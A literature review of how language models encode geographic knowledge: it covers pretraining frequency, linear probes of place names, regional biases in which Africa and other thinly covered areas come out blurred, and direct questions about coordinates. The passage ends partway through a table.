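Country names are more common in text than most other names on a map. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 10,488 names and terms of many kinds, taking their counts directly from the batches of text used to train a model.

They studied facts that have a subject, a relation and an object, such as *Miles Davis*, *plays the* and *trumpet*. They asked whether a model gets from subject to object by a single linear rule that works for every musician:

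$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the activation at the subject's name in a middle layer of the model, and $\mathbf{o}$ is the final activation, from which the model predicts the next word. The weights $W$ and the offset $\mathbf{b}$ are the same for the whole relation. To get $W$, Merullo and colleagues measured how $\mathbf{o}$ responds to small changes in $\mathbf{s}$, averaged the result over eight examples, and rescaled it by a constant for each relation. They did not fit $W$ to the correct answers, as one does with a probe.

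Merullo and colleagues tested the rule by using it to alter an activation. If the rule describes what the model does, it should show how to change the activation for Miles Davis so that the model answers *guitar* instead of *trumpet*. A relation's causality score is the share of such edits that succeed, and they treat a relation scoring above 0.9 as almost perfectly linear. A latitude probe also applies one linear rule to every name, so their results bear on when such a rule can work, although their rule produces a word rather than a number.

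The main models were two versions of OLMo, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. OLMo's developers publish its training text and the order in which the model processed it, so Merullo and colleagues could reconstruct the batches and count how often two names appeared in the same stretch of text. Searching about 2 trillion tokens took 900 processors roughly a day. The researchers scored each relation at eight points in training, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. For a third model, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, they could only count how often two names appeared anywhere in the same document, which gives slightly higher counts. The facts covered 25 relations, including countries' capitals, companies' headquarters and people's mothers. The researchers dropped one, the continent on which a landmark stands, because the answer was Antarctica 74% of the time.

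Causality correlated at 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences of subject and object. It correlated less strongly with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Relations passed a causality of 0.9 once their pairs co-occurred about 1,000 times on average in the larger OLMo, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo. The timing of the co-occurrences made little difference. Relations that had passed the co-occurrence threshold after 41 billion tokens, a fiftieth of the way through training, were very likely to have a good linear rule by then. This is evidence against the idea that the correlation arises only because counts and general ability both rise during training. The lower threshold for the larger OLMo suggests that it learns more from each mention, but Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to settle this.

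The thresholds indicate when a whole type of fact is likely to have a common linear form. They don't show that a town needs 1,000 mentions before a model can place it, because both the counts and the scores are averages over a relation. If one of a relation's ten pairs co-occurs 9,100 times and the other nine co-occur 100 times each, the average is 1,000, although nine pairs are far below it. Similarly, with a score of 0.9, one edit in ten can still fail, and the failures could all be among the rare names.

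Relations differ in more than frequency. A star and its constellation co-occurred only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing a few examples, but the causality score was just 44%. The model evidently recalled most of these rare facts without storing them in a form that a single linear rule could use. If a model stores a town's coordinates this way, a linear probe will misplace the town even though the model can give its location when asked.

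Merullo and colleagues also estimated a term's frequency from how well the linear rule works for it. The estimates for objects were within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time, about 30 percentage points better than estimates from the model's accuracy and confidence alone. However, the method made some large errors when they trained it on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. It estimated about 975,000 occurrences for the constellation Boötes, which occurs 2,817 times. For Princess Diana, who occurs 27,094 times, it estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The method did little better than guessing the average when estimating co-occurrence counts. Researchers therefore can't yet use it in place of real counts for models with secret corpora.

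### Rare facts in question answering

Studies of question answering provide more evidence, with counts for individual facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Harder questions don't explain the gap, because people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

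As in the work on linear rules, how often the two names appeared together mattered more than the frequency of either name. Overall, accuracy correlated with the frequency of the question's subject and with that of the answer. But among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither frequency correlated with accuracy. Even a famous person's name may seldom appear with their birthplace. Kandpal and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Mallen and colleagues, which used popularity on Wikipedia instead of corpus counts and likewise found that accuracy rises with popularity.

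Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on rare questions. Newer results suggest this was too pessimistic, at least for facts recorded in Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts and tried to separate what a model has stored from what it can recall. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, typically about 100 words. They counted it as recalled only if the model could also answer several differently worded questions without the passage.

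| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Most-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled at once | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Gain in recall from reasoning before the answer | 20.1 points | 11.3 points |

On this evidence, most of the remaining gap between rare and popular facts in a strong model comes from failing to recall facts it has stored. Small models still fail to store many facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts neither stored nor answered correctly fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

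Calderon and colleagues use "rare" in a weaker sense than the BLOOM work does. They ranked facts by page views, and every fact came from a Wikipedia article, so even the least-viewed fifth may appear in a fair amount of text. The leading passage could also help a model to guess, although they tried to remove guessable facts. The passage also makes their results harder to apply to maps, because a model being probed for locations usually gets a name with little or no context, which is more like a direct question than a passage to complete. A large error from such a probe could mean that the model never learned where the town is, or that the name alone does not bring out what it learned.

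### Why place names are hard to count

All these comparisons depend on the counts, and place names are harder to count than most words. The Swiss town of Fully has the same spelling as an English adverb. A case-sensitive search removes most of the false matches but keeps every sentence that begins with the adverb. If the corpus has 2,000 real mentions of the town and 200,000 such sentences, the count is about a hundred times too high. These errors are worst for rare names. London also has false matches, such as the writer Jack London and the city in Ontario, but they are a small fraction of its very large count.

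To measure how bad the problem is, Basu and colleagues tested several ways of identifying the country behind a place name. They ran the tests first on about 57,000 places with at least 10,000 inhabitants, then on sentences about ten countries with small economies, including Botswana, Guyana and Yemen. Precision is the share of a method's identifications that are right, and recall is the share of real mentions it finds.

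| Method | Precision, places worldwide | Recall, places worldwide | Precision, ten small economies | Recall, ten small economies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching names against a list | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Software that tags names in text | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a place-name database | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Simple matching catches most mentions but usually gets the country wrong, especially for the small economies. Tagging software makes fewer false matches but misses about four in five mentions from those countries. A language model with a database does well on both, but running one over trillions of tokens would be very expensive. Kandpal and colleagues used an older automatic method that links names to database entries, which took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text. Of the 300 selected documents they checked, 33% contained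 the answer and another 27% had some relevant information.

Many researchers leave out names that are hard to count, which can bias the sample. Zhou and colleagues removed Chad, Jordan, Mali, Georgia and Guinea from their comparison of countries because those names have other meanings. Three of the five are in Africa. Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question for which they found no relevant document, reasonably assuming that the search had usually failed. But some of those questions may have asked about facts that were absent from the corpus, and those facts would have been the rarest of all.

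Miscounting probably makes frequency look less important than it is. When an obscure town that the model places badly has an inflated count, it is grouped with the common names and weakens the correlation between frequency and accuracy. But ambiguity can also harm the model, which has to learn from the same text that *Fully* is sometimes a town. Some errors that seem to come from rarity could come from this ambiguity instead, and better counts would not remove them.

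Researchers sometimes avoid these problems by counting mentions of countries instead of towns, as in work that correlates coordinate errors in the Pythia models with country counts. This gives every town in Nigeria the same value, from Lagos to the smallest village. BERT's vocabulary shows how much country and town counts can differ. A word generally needed about 10,000 occurrences to get its own entry. Of the 159 single-word country names, 134 have an entry. Among cities of more than 100,000 people, 46 of 67 in the United Kingdom have one, but only two of 92 in Nigeria do. A correlation with country counts is therefore evidence about regional coverage, but weak evidence about whether errors are larger for rarely mentioned towns than for often mentioned ones in the same country.

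Coordinates are harder to count than a fact like Dante's birthplace, for which one can count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. A town's latitude seldom appears in text, so a model has to infer it from context. The number of documents that mention the town together with its country or province would be a workable substitute, though it would miss other words that help to place the town.

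### Removing and adding text

A correlation between counts and accuracy does not show that more mentions would help. Frequently mentioned places also tend to be rich, to lie in well-covered regions and to have names that the tokenizer does not split. Any of these could explain part of their higher accuracy. To separate these factors from the number of mentions, researchers have to change the training text and retrain the model.

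Kandpal and colleagues tested the effect of document counts by deleting documents. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web corpus, then grouped trivia questions by how many relevant documents the corpus contained and chose 100 from each group. They removed every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. Losing that much text made the second model slightly worse in general, so they looked only at the questions whose documents they had removed. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with only a few, because the first model had mostly got those wrong too.

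The experiment is good evidence that plentiful text causes a model to know a fact. It is less informative about rare facts, because it compares some documents with none and does not test whether a model would learn a fact if its ten documents became a hundred. This kind of deletion might also damage a map less than it damages trivia answers. Karkada and colleagues found that the months still formed a circle after every co-occurrence of two months was removed. Similarly, a model trained without any document that names both a town and its province could still place the town roughly from the other contexts in which it appears.

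In their 2022 work, Zhou and colleagues instead added text. They chose 20 countries at random and trained BERT further on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences about each, repeating the training text four times. BERT's accuracy at restoring the hidden names of those countries rose by 13%, while its accuracy on other countries fell by 3%. Part of the gain may have come from BERT guessing the 20 countries more often, which would raise its accuracy on them even if it had learned nothing new about them. They made up 17% of all its guesses before the extra training and more than twice that share afterwards.

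Adding text without changing the balance between countries did much less. Multilingual BERT, whose training text includes Wikipedia in 104 other languages, restored the names of low-GDP countries 15% of the time and those of high-GDP countries 29% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the additional text repeated the existing imbalance, since much of it came from large European editions such as German, French and Polish. Kandpal and colleagues compared five English corpora that different groups had collected in different ways, and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between their document counts for the same trivia questions. Facts that are rare in one corpus tend to be rare in the others, so combining corpora would do little to fill the gaps.

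Lu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both saw rare material crowded out in small models, which is further evidence that exposure matters. None of these experiments varies how often a town is mentioned and then measures the error in its recovered position. An experiment could do this by inventing towns in a well-covered country and a thinly covered one, adding 10, 100 or 1,000 sentences about each to the training text, and reading out their coordinates after training. If the towns in the thinly covered country were located less accurately at every sentence count, regional coverage would matter independently of how often a town is mentioned.

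## Probes of place names: which regions come out blurred

Nobody has yet run that experiment with invented towns, so the evidence about regions comes from real place names, mostly in finished models whose training text researchers did not control. Probes of these names show fairly clearly how much detail the recovered map has. It is harder to establish which regions are most blurred, because the probe and the error measure can also make some regions look more accurate than others.

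### From the right continent to the right country

Maps recovered in 2021 were only accurate enough to show continents. Liétard and colleagues put each city's name into short sentences such as *He lives in X* and fitted linear probes to the activations at the name. The best model, the larger version of BERT, placed cities an average of 3,077 km from their true positions, and GPT-2 placed them 4,498 km away. Probes fitted to randomly shuffled coordinates were off by about 7,000 km, so the models did encode some information about location, including some about the country. In every model, cities in the same country had more similar vectors than cities in different countries, but the difference was large in Word2Vec (average similarities of 0.51 and 0.24) and tiny in GPT-2 (0.90 and 0.89).

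Barenholtz shows the extent to which larger models have improved on this. The study takes the places in Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset and fits the same kind of probe to three kinds of representation. The first is the average of the static vectors for the words in a name, so two towns called Santiago get the same vector. The second is entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one vector for each English Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and from the articles it is linked with. The two Santiagos therefore get different vectors. The third is the activations of Pythia and Llama-2, models that receive only the name and must infer which place it refers to.

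| Read from | Median error | Order within countries, latitude (r) | Order within countries, longitude (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 3,480 km | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| fastText, average of words | 3,038 km | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 2,879 km | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 2,448 km | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 1,192 km | 0.21 | 0.13 |
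| Llama-2, 7 billion | 758 km | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The table covers the 5,984 test places that have an entity vector. The median error is 758 km for Llama-2, roughly the distance from London to Zurich, and 2,448 km for the entity vectors, roughly the distance from London to Moscow. The last two columns measure how well a probe orders the towns within a country from south to north and from west to east. Even Llama-2 does poorly on both, and its scores are slightly lower (0.35 and 0.23) on a larger set that includes places without an entity vector.

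### What knowing the country is worth

To find out how much of a probe's success comes from getting the country right, Barenholtz compares it with a predictor whose only information about a test place is its true country. The predictor assigns each test place the average coordinates of the training places in that country. If the Peruvian training places average 11° south, every Peruvian test place gets a latitude of 11° south, including Piura, which is actually at 5° south, and Tacna, at 18° south.

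Predicting each place's location from its country's average coordinates gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, while the Llama-2 probe reaches 0.88 for both. The comparison favors the country averages, because that method is given the correct country and the model has to infer it. But it shows that a probe could match the published score without any information about where a town lies within its country.

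The measure of order within countries removes this advantage. Barenholtz subtracts the country's average from each test place's true latitude, does the same with the predicted latitudes, and correlates the results. Tacna's true value becomes about −7° and Piura's about +6°. The country-average predictor scores 0 because its answers do not vary within a country. Shifting a probe's predictions for the whole of Peru 500 km north would not change its score. With correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, the Llama-2 predictions account for only about 12% of the variation in latitude within countries and 5% of the variation in longitude. Large countries affect these figures most because their towns differ most from the national average.

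A further test separates misplaced countries from misplaced towns. Barenholtz replaced each Llama-2 prediction with the average prediction for that place's true country, which erases everything the probe had recovered about position within countries. R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and to 0.94 for longitude. That leaves 7% of the variation in latitude unexplained. The real spread of towns within countries accounts for 4%, so only about 3% can come from misplaced countries. The other 9 of the original 12 percentage points come from towns misplaced relative to their own country's average. The typical country is therefore roughly in the right place, but its towns are scattered too widely or in the wrong order around that point. This result averages over places, so a badly displaced African country would hardly affect it.

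Some studies supply the country along with the place name, which makes the task much easier. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) used strings such as "Manhattan, United States" to test whether embeddings treat longitude as circular. Good results on such strings are weak evidence of how well a town can be located from its name alone.

### Is the detail missing, or does the probe miss it?

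The activations may contain information about the order of places within a country even when a probe recovers that order poorly. A probe is fitted to minimise its total squared error, and almost all the variation in the coordinates lies between countries, so capturing detail within them reduces the error only slightly.

Barenholtz's own control suggests that this matters a good deal. It removes from the activations everything a linear rule can predict from a place's country, then fits a new probe to the remainder. As expected, the new probe recovers almost nothing of the world map, with an R² of 0.01 or less, but it orders towns within countries much better than the original did. For Llama-2, the correlation rises from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude, and Pythia improves even more. The activations therefore contain more local detail than the world map shows.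 Some of this detail is also present in static embeddings, since removing the part shared with them lowers the Llama-2 correlations to 0.46 and 0.39.

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted separate probes to places in two smaller areas, the United States and New York City, and these probes lead to the same conclusion.

| Area | Llama-2, 7 billion (R²) | Llama-2, 70 billion (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.911 |
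| United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |

On this evidence, even the smallest Llama-2 has a good internal map of the United States, although the world probe orders towns within countries badly. The map loses accuracy somewhere between the scale of a state and that of a street. Gurnee and Tegmark expected the low score for New York because most of the schools, churches and public buildings in that dataset are obscure.

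The United States is the best-covered large country in English text, so its map is probably close to the best case. Neither study fits a separate probe to a thinly covered country such as Bolivia or Chad, which would test whether local detail depends on coverage. American places may also be easier to locate because of their names. About a quarter of the names in the world dataset originally had a state or province attached, as in *Dallas County, Iowa*, and Gurnee and Tegmark kept it by rewriting them as *Iowa's Dallas County*. Wikipedia's titles for American places often include the state, so the name may indicate roughly where in the country a place is, which the name of a town in Mali rarely does.

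### Withholding a country or a continent

A probe could produce a good world map from a model that has no geometry and encodes only which country a place is in, as a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. To predict latitude, the probe could give the France feature a weight of 46° and the Peru feature −11°. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by withholding one country at a time from the probe's training. If the model had only separate country features, a probe trained without French examples could not learn the weight for France and would place French towns more or less at random.

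When a country was withheld from the probe's training data, the average proximity error for the largest Llama-2 rose from 0.071 to 0.164, still far below the 0.5 of random placement. The smallest model's error rose from 0.071 to 0.170. The probe tended to place a withheld country in the right direction from the rest of the map but not at the right location. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for real geometry, since the model might instead have features for groups of countries. Withholding the boroughs of New York raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to random.

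When Barenholtz withheld whole continents, the probes' predictions for those continents were worse than guessing the mean for every representation in the study. For Llama-2, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. The table gives the median error in latitude.

| Continent withheld | GloVe | Pythia, 2.8 billion | Llama-2, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 12.0° | 9.0° | 6.5° |
| Africa | 24.7° | 17.5° | 19.5° |
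| Americas | 19.1° | 18.9° | 26.6° |
| Europe | 37.8° | 39.7° | 34.4° |
| Oceania | 61.2° | 45.4° | 54.4° |
| None (random split) | 12° | 5° | 3° |

These results are compatible with Gurnee and Tegmark's. When only Peru is missing, the probe can still learn from Ecuador and Bolivia what Andean and Spanish-language associations imply about location. When the Americas are missing, the places with the most similar associations may be in Spain or the Philippines. The median longitude error for the Americas in Llama-2 is 152°, so the probe puts a typical place there on the wrong side of the world. The measures also differ. Proximity error can stay moderate even when a country has shifted far enough to lower R² sharply.

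A withheld region is missing from the probe's training but not from the corpus. Llama-2 learned from an enormous amount of text about Europe, and yet the Llama-2 probe without European examples is off by 34° of latitude there, which would put Brussels level with northern Senegal. Africa, which the corpus covers much more thinly, does better by 15°. The errors in the table therefore do not rank the continents by coverage. They seem to depend more on where a continent lies relative to the others. Europe is at the northern end of the map and most of Oceania at the southern end, so the probe has to extrapolate, while Asia's latitudes overlap heavily with those of the remaining continents. (Oceania's longitudes, which are also badly wrong, have an edge problem of their own.)

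In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) built an artificial case of a region that is entirely absent from the training text. Park trained small models only on answers to seven kinds of geometric problem about 5,075 real cities, each identified just by a code number, and left out 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. The models had no basis for locating the invented cities until further training included problems about them. Further training on angle problems helped the models use the new cities in every kind of problem. After further training on distances alone, a model could use them only in distance problems, which shows that a few facts about a new place do not always give it a usable position on the map.

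### Regions where the probe has few examples

A probe trained without European examples misplaces European towns by thousands of kilometres, even though the model has plenty of information about them. Ordinary scores for African places could reflect a milder form of the same error, because the probe is trained on few African examples. The training set includes only about 1,900 of the African places that GloVe covers, while the probe on the smallest Llama-2 has 4,096 weights for each coordinate. European and American examples will largely determine those weights, and if Llama-2 encodes African locations somewhat differently, the probe will misplace them.

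This complicates the most direct evidence that some regions are blurred. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) used the same world dataset and found large errors in Oceania, South Asia and South America, and the smallest errors around the latitudes of North America and Europe. Sparse coverage in the corpus would produce this pattern, but sparse coverage in the probe's training set could produce much of it too, and the two usually occur together. Fitting the probe to equal numbers of places from each region would help separate the two causes. If the error for Africa then fell to the European level, the model already had the information.

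Errors in kilometres are also hard to compare between regions, because knowing which country a town is in narrows down its position more when the country is small. Knowing that a town is in Rwanda places it to within about 150 km, while a town in southern Brazil can be more than 2,000 km from the middle of the country. A region of small countries will therefore look sharper than a region of large ones, even if a model has learned equally little local detail about both. Proximity error only partly corrects for this, because it is lenient where the dataset has few places.

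### Which countries a model groups together

Other methods identify which countries or cities a model treats as similar, without fitting coordinates. This gets around the shortage of African training examples but has other problems.

Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2023), in *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, studied individual units in three language models, GPT-2, mGPT and a small version of BLOOM. For each country, they collected 100 news sentences that mention it and 300 that do not. They found the units whose responses best separated the two sets, and kept up to 50 per layer as the country's "expert units". They counted two countries as similar if they shared many expert units. For example, if Peru and Chile had 50 units each and 20 in common, their similarity would be 20 out of 80 distinct units, or 0.25. They then joined all the countries into a network along the strongest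 similarities and compared it with a real map.

With English sentences from American news sites, about 50% of the countries were connected to real neighbours within two steps of the network. Latin American, African and European countries formed fairly clear groups, as did India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Australia, New Zealand and Canada were also grouped together, which reflects shared language and history more than distance. Masking the names of countries, people and organisations in the sentences did not break the network's links, and for mGPT it improved them. This supports the view that much of the geographic signal comes from ordinary vocabulary.

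However, the score depends on how the sentence sets are built. English news from sources outside the United States gave much poorer networks, apparently because the sentences that didn't mention the country were too similar to those that did. BLOOM scored almost as well on incoherent random text as on real news. Scores were also lower in several other languages. The results are not broken down by world region, and only 13 of the 69 countries and territories are African, so the 50% figure could hide large regional differences.

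Text generated by the same models concentrated on a few countries. It included names from 246 countries and territories, but about 11.5% of all the names belonged to the United States. A model can therefore group countries sensibly and still generate text mostly about the prominent ones.

In newer models, too, the distances between countries only partly follow world regions. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured these distances for 75 countries in the activations of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Countries that were close together in one model were usually close together in the others. Random errors would make this agreement less likely, so a common cause, such as similar training text, is plausible.

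### City names on six continents

*Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models* (Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed regional comparison. They tested about ten models, from BERT to Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, on cities with more than 100,000 people. One test counts the cities that have their own entry in a model's vocabulary, as a rough sign of coverage. Another checks whether the model can name a city's country, with BERT and its relatives filling in a hidden word and the newer models answering a question. A third measures how well the distances between cities' vectors match the distances on the ground, using the 50 largest cities on each continent.

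| | North America | South America | Europe | Africa | Asia | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cities | 639 | 477 | 896 | 582 | 2,289 | 30 |
| Cities in BERT's vocabulary | 33.8% | 4.8% | 22.9% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 60.0% |
| Correct country, BERT | 21.3% | 32.9% | 37.2% | 19.2% | 52.9% | 33.3% |
| Correct country, Llama 2 | 72.5% | 71.9% | 71.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% | 96.7% |
| Correct country, Llama 3 | 78.4% | 76.5% | 70.5% | 70.6% | 81.4% | 93.3% |
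| Correct country, GPT-3.5 | 75.1% | 80.1% | 70.9% | 80.6% | 84.3% | 93.3% |
| Match of distances (R²), Llama 3 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

The vocabulary test works only for BERT and similar models, because newer models split nearly all city names into pieces, and the few they keep whole tend to be ordinary words, such as *Bath*. Even for BERT, the test predicts the continent scores poorly. Asia has the smallest share of cities in the vocabulary but by far the highest share of correct countries. One likely reason is that a large share of Asia's cities are in China and India, so a model that recognises a name as Chinese or Indian gets the country right.

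Decoupes and colleagues conclude that Africa is the continent the models know least well. Their figures support this for BERT, two related models and Llama 2, but Africa and Europe are level in Llama 3, and Africa is almost ten points ahead of Europe in GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 named the right country for 91% of African capitals, a higher share than for any other continent. Older models therefore did have less of this basic knowledge about Africa, but the gap had largely closed by GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. The models only had to name the country, so the results don't show whether they can place a town within Nigeria.

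Shared names also distort the scores. When a model gives the European country for an American city called Paris, Rome or Athens, the answer counts as an error, which lowers North America's score. Island states have the same effect in the test on capitals. Multilingual BERT got 58% of the capitals right but 25% of the larger set of cities. Decoupes and colleagues found that small changes to the wording of the sentence altered its performance considerably.

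Distances between vectors match distances on the ground poorly in every region. The match is best in Europe and Asia, but in Llama 3 it is no better for North America than for Africa, so these scores do not simply follow coverage. They also cannot be compared with a probe's R², because the distance between two vectors reflects everything the vectors encode, including a city's size, fame and language, whereas a probe picks out the part related to location.

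GeoLM, one of the models compared, is BERT with further training on sentences about neighbouring places, generated from the online map OpenStreetMap. In Asia, the match of distances rose from 0.09 in BERT to 0.32 in GeoLM, and in Europe it rose from 0.25 to 0.37. In Africa it rose only from 0.07 to 0.09, and in South America it fell. The extra training may have helped least there because OpenStreetMap is also less complete for regions that text covers less.

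### Are African cities too far apart?

Decoupes and colleagues also ask whether some countries are isolated in a model's vectors. They define a distortion index for a pair of cities:

$$\text{GDI} = \frac{1 + D_{\text{sem}}}{1 + D_{\text{geo}}}$$

$D_{\text{sem}}$ is one minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and $D_{\text{geo}}$ is the distance on the ground, scaled to between 0 and 1. An index above 1 is supposed to mean that the vectors are too far apart. For BERT, the averages are 1.11 in Europe, 1.09 in Africa, 1.07 in Asia, 1.00 in North America, 0.99 in South America and 0.88 in Oceania. Decoupes and colleagues take this to mean that Africa and Eastern Europe are isolated and that Oceania is abnormally close to everywhere else.

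The index may mostly reflect the positions of the continents on the globe. Suppose a model gave every pair of cities the same $D_{\text{sem}}$ of 0.5, and so had no regional distortion. If European cities have an average $D_{\text{geo}}$ of 0.3 to the rest of the world and Oceanian cities 0.6, the index is still 1.15 for Europe and 0.94 for Oceania, which is 81% of Europe's value. In the published results, Oceania's average is between 78% and 81% of Europe's in all eight models, even though the models differ greatly in design and training. One would expect such a constant ratio if geography, and not the models, produced most of the difference.

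Their other evidence for isolation is better. Before any correction for geography, the countries whose cities lie furthest from the rest in BERT include Burkina Faso, Mauritania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Decoupes and colleagues also found the five cities with the most similar vectors to each city. For cities in China, Western Europe and North America, many of the five are in the same country, while the vectors of African cities are often closer to those of Western cities than to those of neighbouring cities. This is partly because a country with only three large cities cannot supply all five. But the pattern remains when we count similar cities on the same continent instead, even though Africa has hundreds of cities.

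Decoupes and colleagues suggest that African cities seldom appear together in text and appear more often with foreign cities. If so, the assumption that co-occurrence depends on distance in the same way everywhere would fail in the regions with the thinnest coverage. They did not count co-occurrences to check this, but it could be done for a model whose training corpus is public.

### Whether models use the locations that probes find

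All these methods measure what a researcher can extract from a model, but the model may not use that information when it answers a question. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence of use in single neurons and found some whose activity follows a place's location or an event's date. When they fixed one of the date neurons at different values, the smallest Llama-2 changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) altered the spatial representations in two older models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, which changed how well the models predicted the next word and performed a task that depends on location.

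These experiments make it likely that models use some of their geographic information, but the experiments do not compare regions. A linear probe may also miss locations that a model can use, just as a single linear rule missed many of the constellations that OLMo could name.

A blurred region does not always mean worse performance on practical tasks. Decoupes and colleagues examined published scores for models that sort tweets about 19 natural disasters into categories such as damage or rescue. Four language models averaged 0.87 on an earthquake in Ecuador and 0.85 on one in Mexico, but only 0.69 on Hurricane Dorian. The type of disaster seemed to matter more than the region. But most place references in the Ecuadorian and Mexican tweets were just the name of the country, so sorting the tweets required hardly any of the local detail that was missing in the probes.

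## Asking models directly about coordinates and national statistics

Researchers can also ask a model for a coordinate or a statistic and score its answer. This works even when the developer keeps the model's activations private, and it measures what a user would receive. A wrong answer is harder to interpret than a bad probe score, though, because the model may encode a fact correctly but output it incorrectly.

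The newest results by continent come from *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), which tested 34 models on 9,045 questions. All the model families did worst on questions about Africa and Asia and best on those about the Americas and Europe. Each answer is a list of three to ten items from a Wikipedia table, such as the songs by one singer that were nominated for a certain award. The score runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missing and invented items. GPT-5.4 scored 36.5, the highest among models that answered without a reasoning step, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.7 with one.

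This ranking is only weak evidence about coverage. North America accounts for 78% of the questions, which leaves about 2,000 for all other continents combined. The questions also differ between continents, because annotators chose tables about popular subjects and wrote whatever questions the tables allowed. For most models, South America had the highest score outside North America, although Basu and colleagues found that English captions mention it even less often than Africa. South America's score could be high because its questions were easier, and part of Africa's low score could likewise be due to question difficulty.

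### Asking for a town's coordinates

The most detailed recent test of coordinates covers a single country. In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Decoupes and Guille asked 29 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families for the coordinates of the 1,000 most populous towns in mainland France. The best model, a 24-billion-parameter version of Mistral, was off by 87 km on average. France is rich and well covered, so this is probably close to the best these models can do.

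Several Mistral and Llama models left the minus sign off longitudes west of Greenwich, an error that had little to do with knowledge of France. Brest lies at 4.5° west, so without the sign it lands near Troyes, about 660 km to the east. In France this affects only the western towns, but in a worldwide test it would affect all of the Americas. If a model also dropped the sign from latitudes, it would move Lusaka, in Zambia, about 3,400 km north into Sudan. A continent could therefore score badly because of how models write numbers, even if the corpus covers it well.

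Many of the smaller models could not give usable coordinates. Decoupes and Guille excluded any model version that gave unusable answers for more than a quarter of the towns. They also fitted probes to the models' activations, and the probes consistently did better when the prompt asked for the town's location or coordinates than when it contained only the town's name. This supports the earlier suspicion that prompting with only a name does not elicit everything a model has learned about a place.

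Models do much better when the question describes the place. Xie, Park and colleagues, in *Using large language models to address the bottleneck of georeferencing natural history* (2025), gave models the locality notes from 5,000 plant specimens collected around the world. Such notes may mention a road, a river or the distance to a town. The median error was 9.7 km for GPT-4o and 12.3 km for DeepSeek's chat model, compared with 23.4 km for GEOLocate, a program that museums use for this task. On a sample of 100 specimens, the two models were about as accurate as people who looked the places up by hand.

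Much of this accuracy comes from the information supplied. Placing every specimen at the centre of its county, or the local equivalent, gives a median error of 18.2 km without any language model. GPT-4o roughly halves that error, but it is given far more than a name. Xie and colleagues also left out the worst 5% of each method's results. This hardly changes the median, but it removes 250 of the 5,000 specimens, including any that a model placed on the wrong continent.

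The best models had median errors mostly within 5 km in the United States, Western Europe and Australia, but also in southern Africa and Southeast Asia. They were less accurate in the Andes, the Rocky Mountains and central Australia, so accuracy did not simply depend on whether a country was rich or poor. Every method, including the manual one, was more accurate for sites with more human activity around them, so remote sites may be harder to locate from their notes regardless of what a model has learned.

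### From coordinates back to the map

Stillman and Kruspe, in *Biased Geolocation in LLMs* (2025), reversed the task by giving four models coordinates and asking which country each point was in. They used 20 random points on land in each of 177 countries. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of 20 per country. The last column counts an answer as correct if the country named is on the right continent.

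| | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion | Llama 3, 70 billion | Phi-3-mini | Right continent, Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 15.7 |
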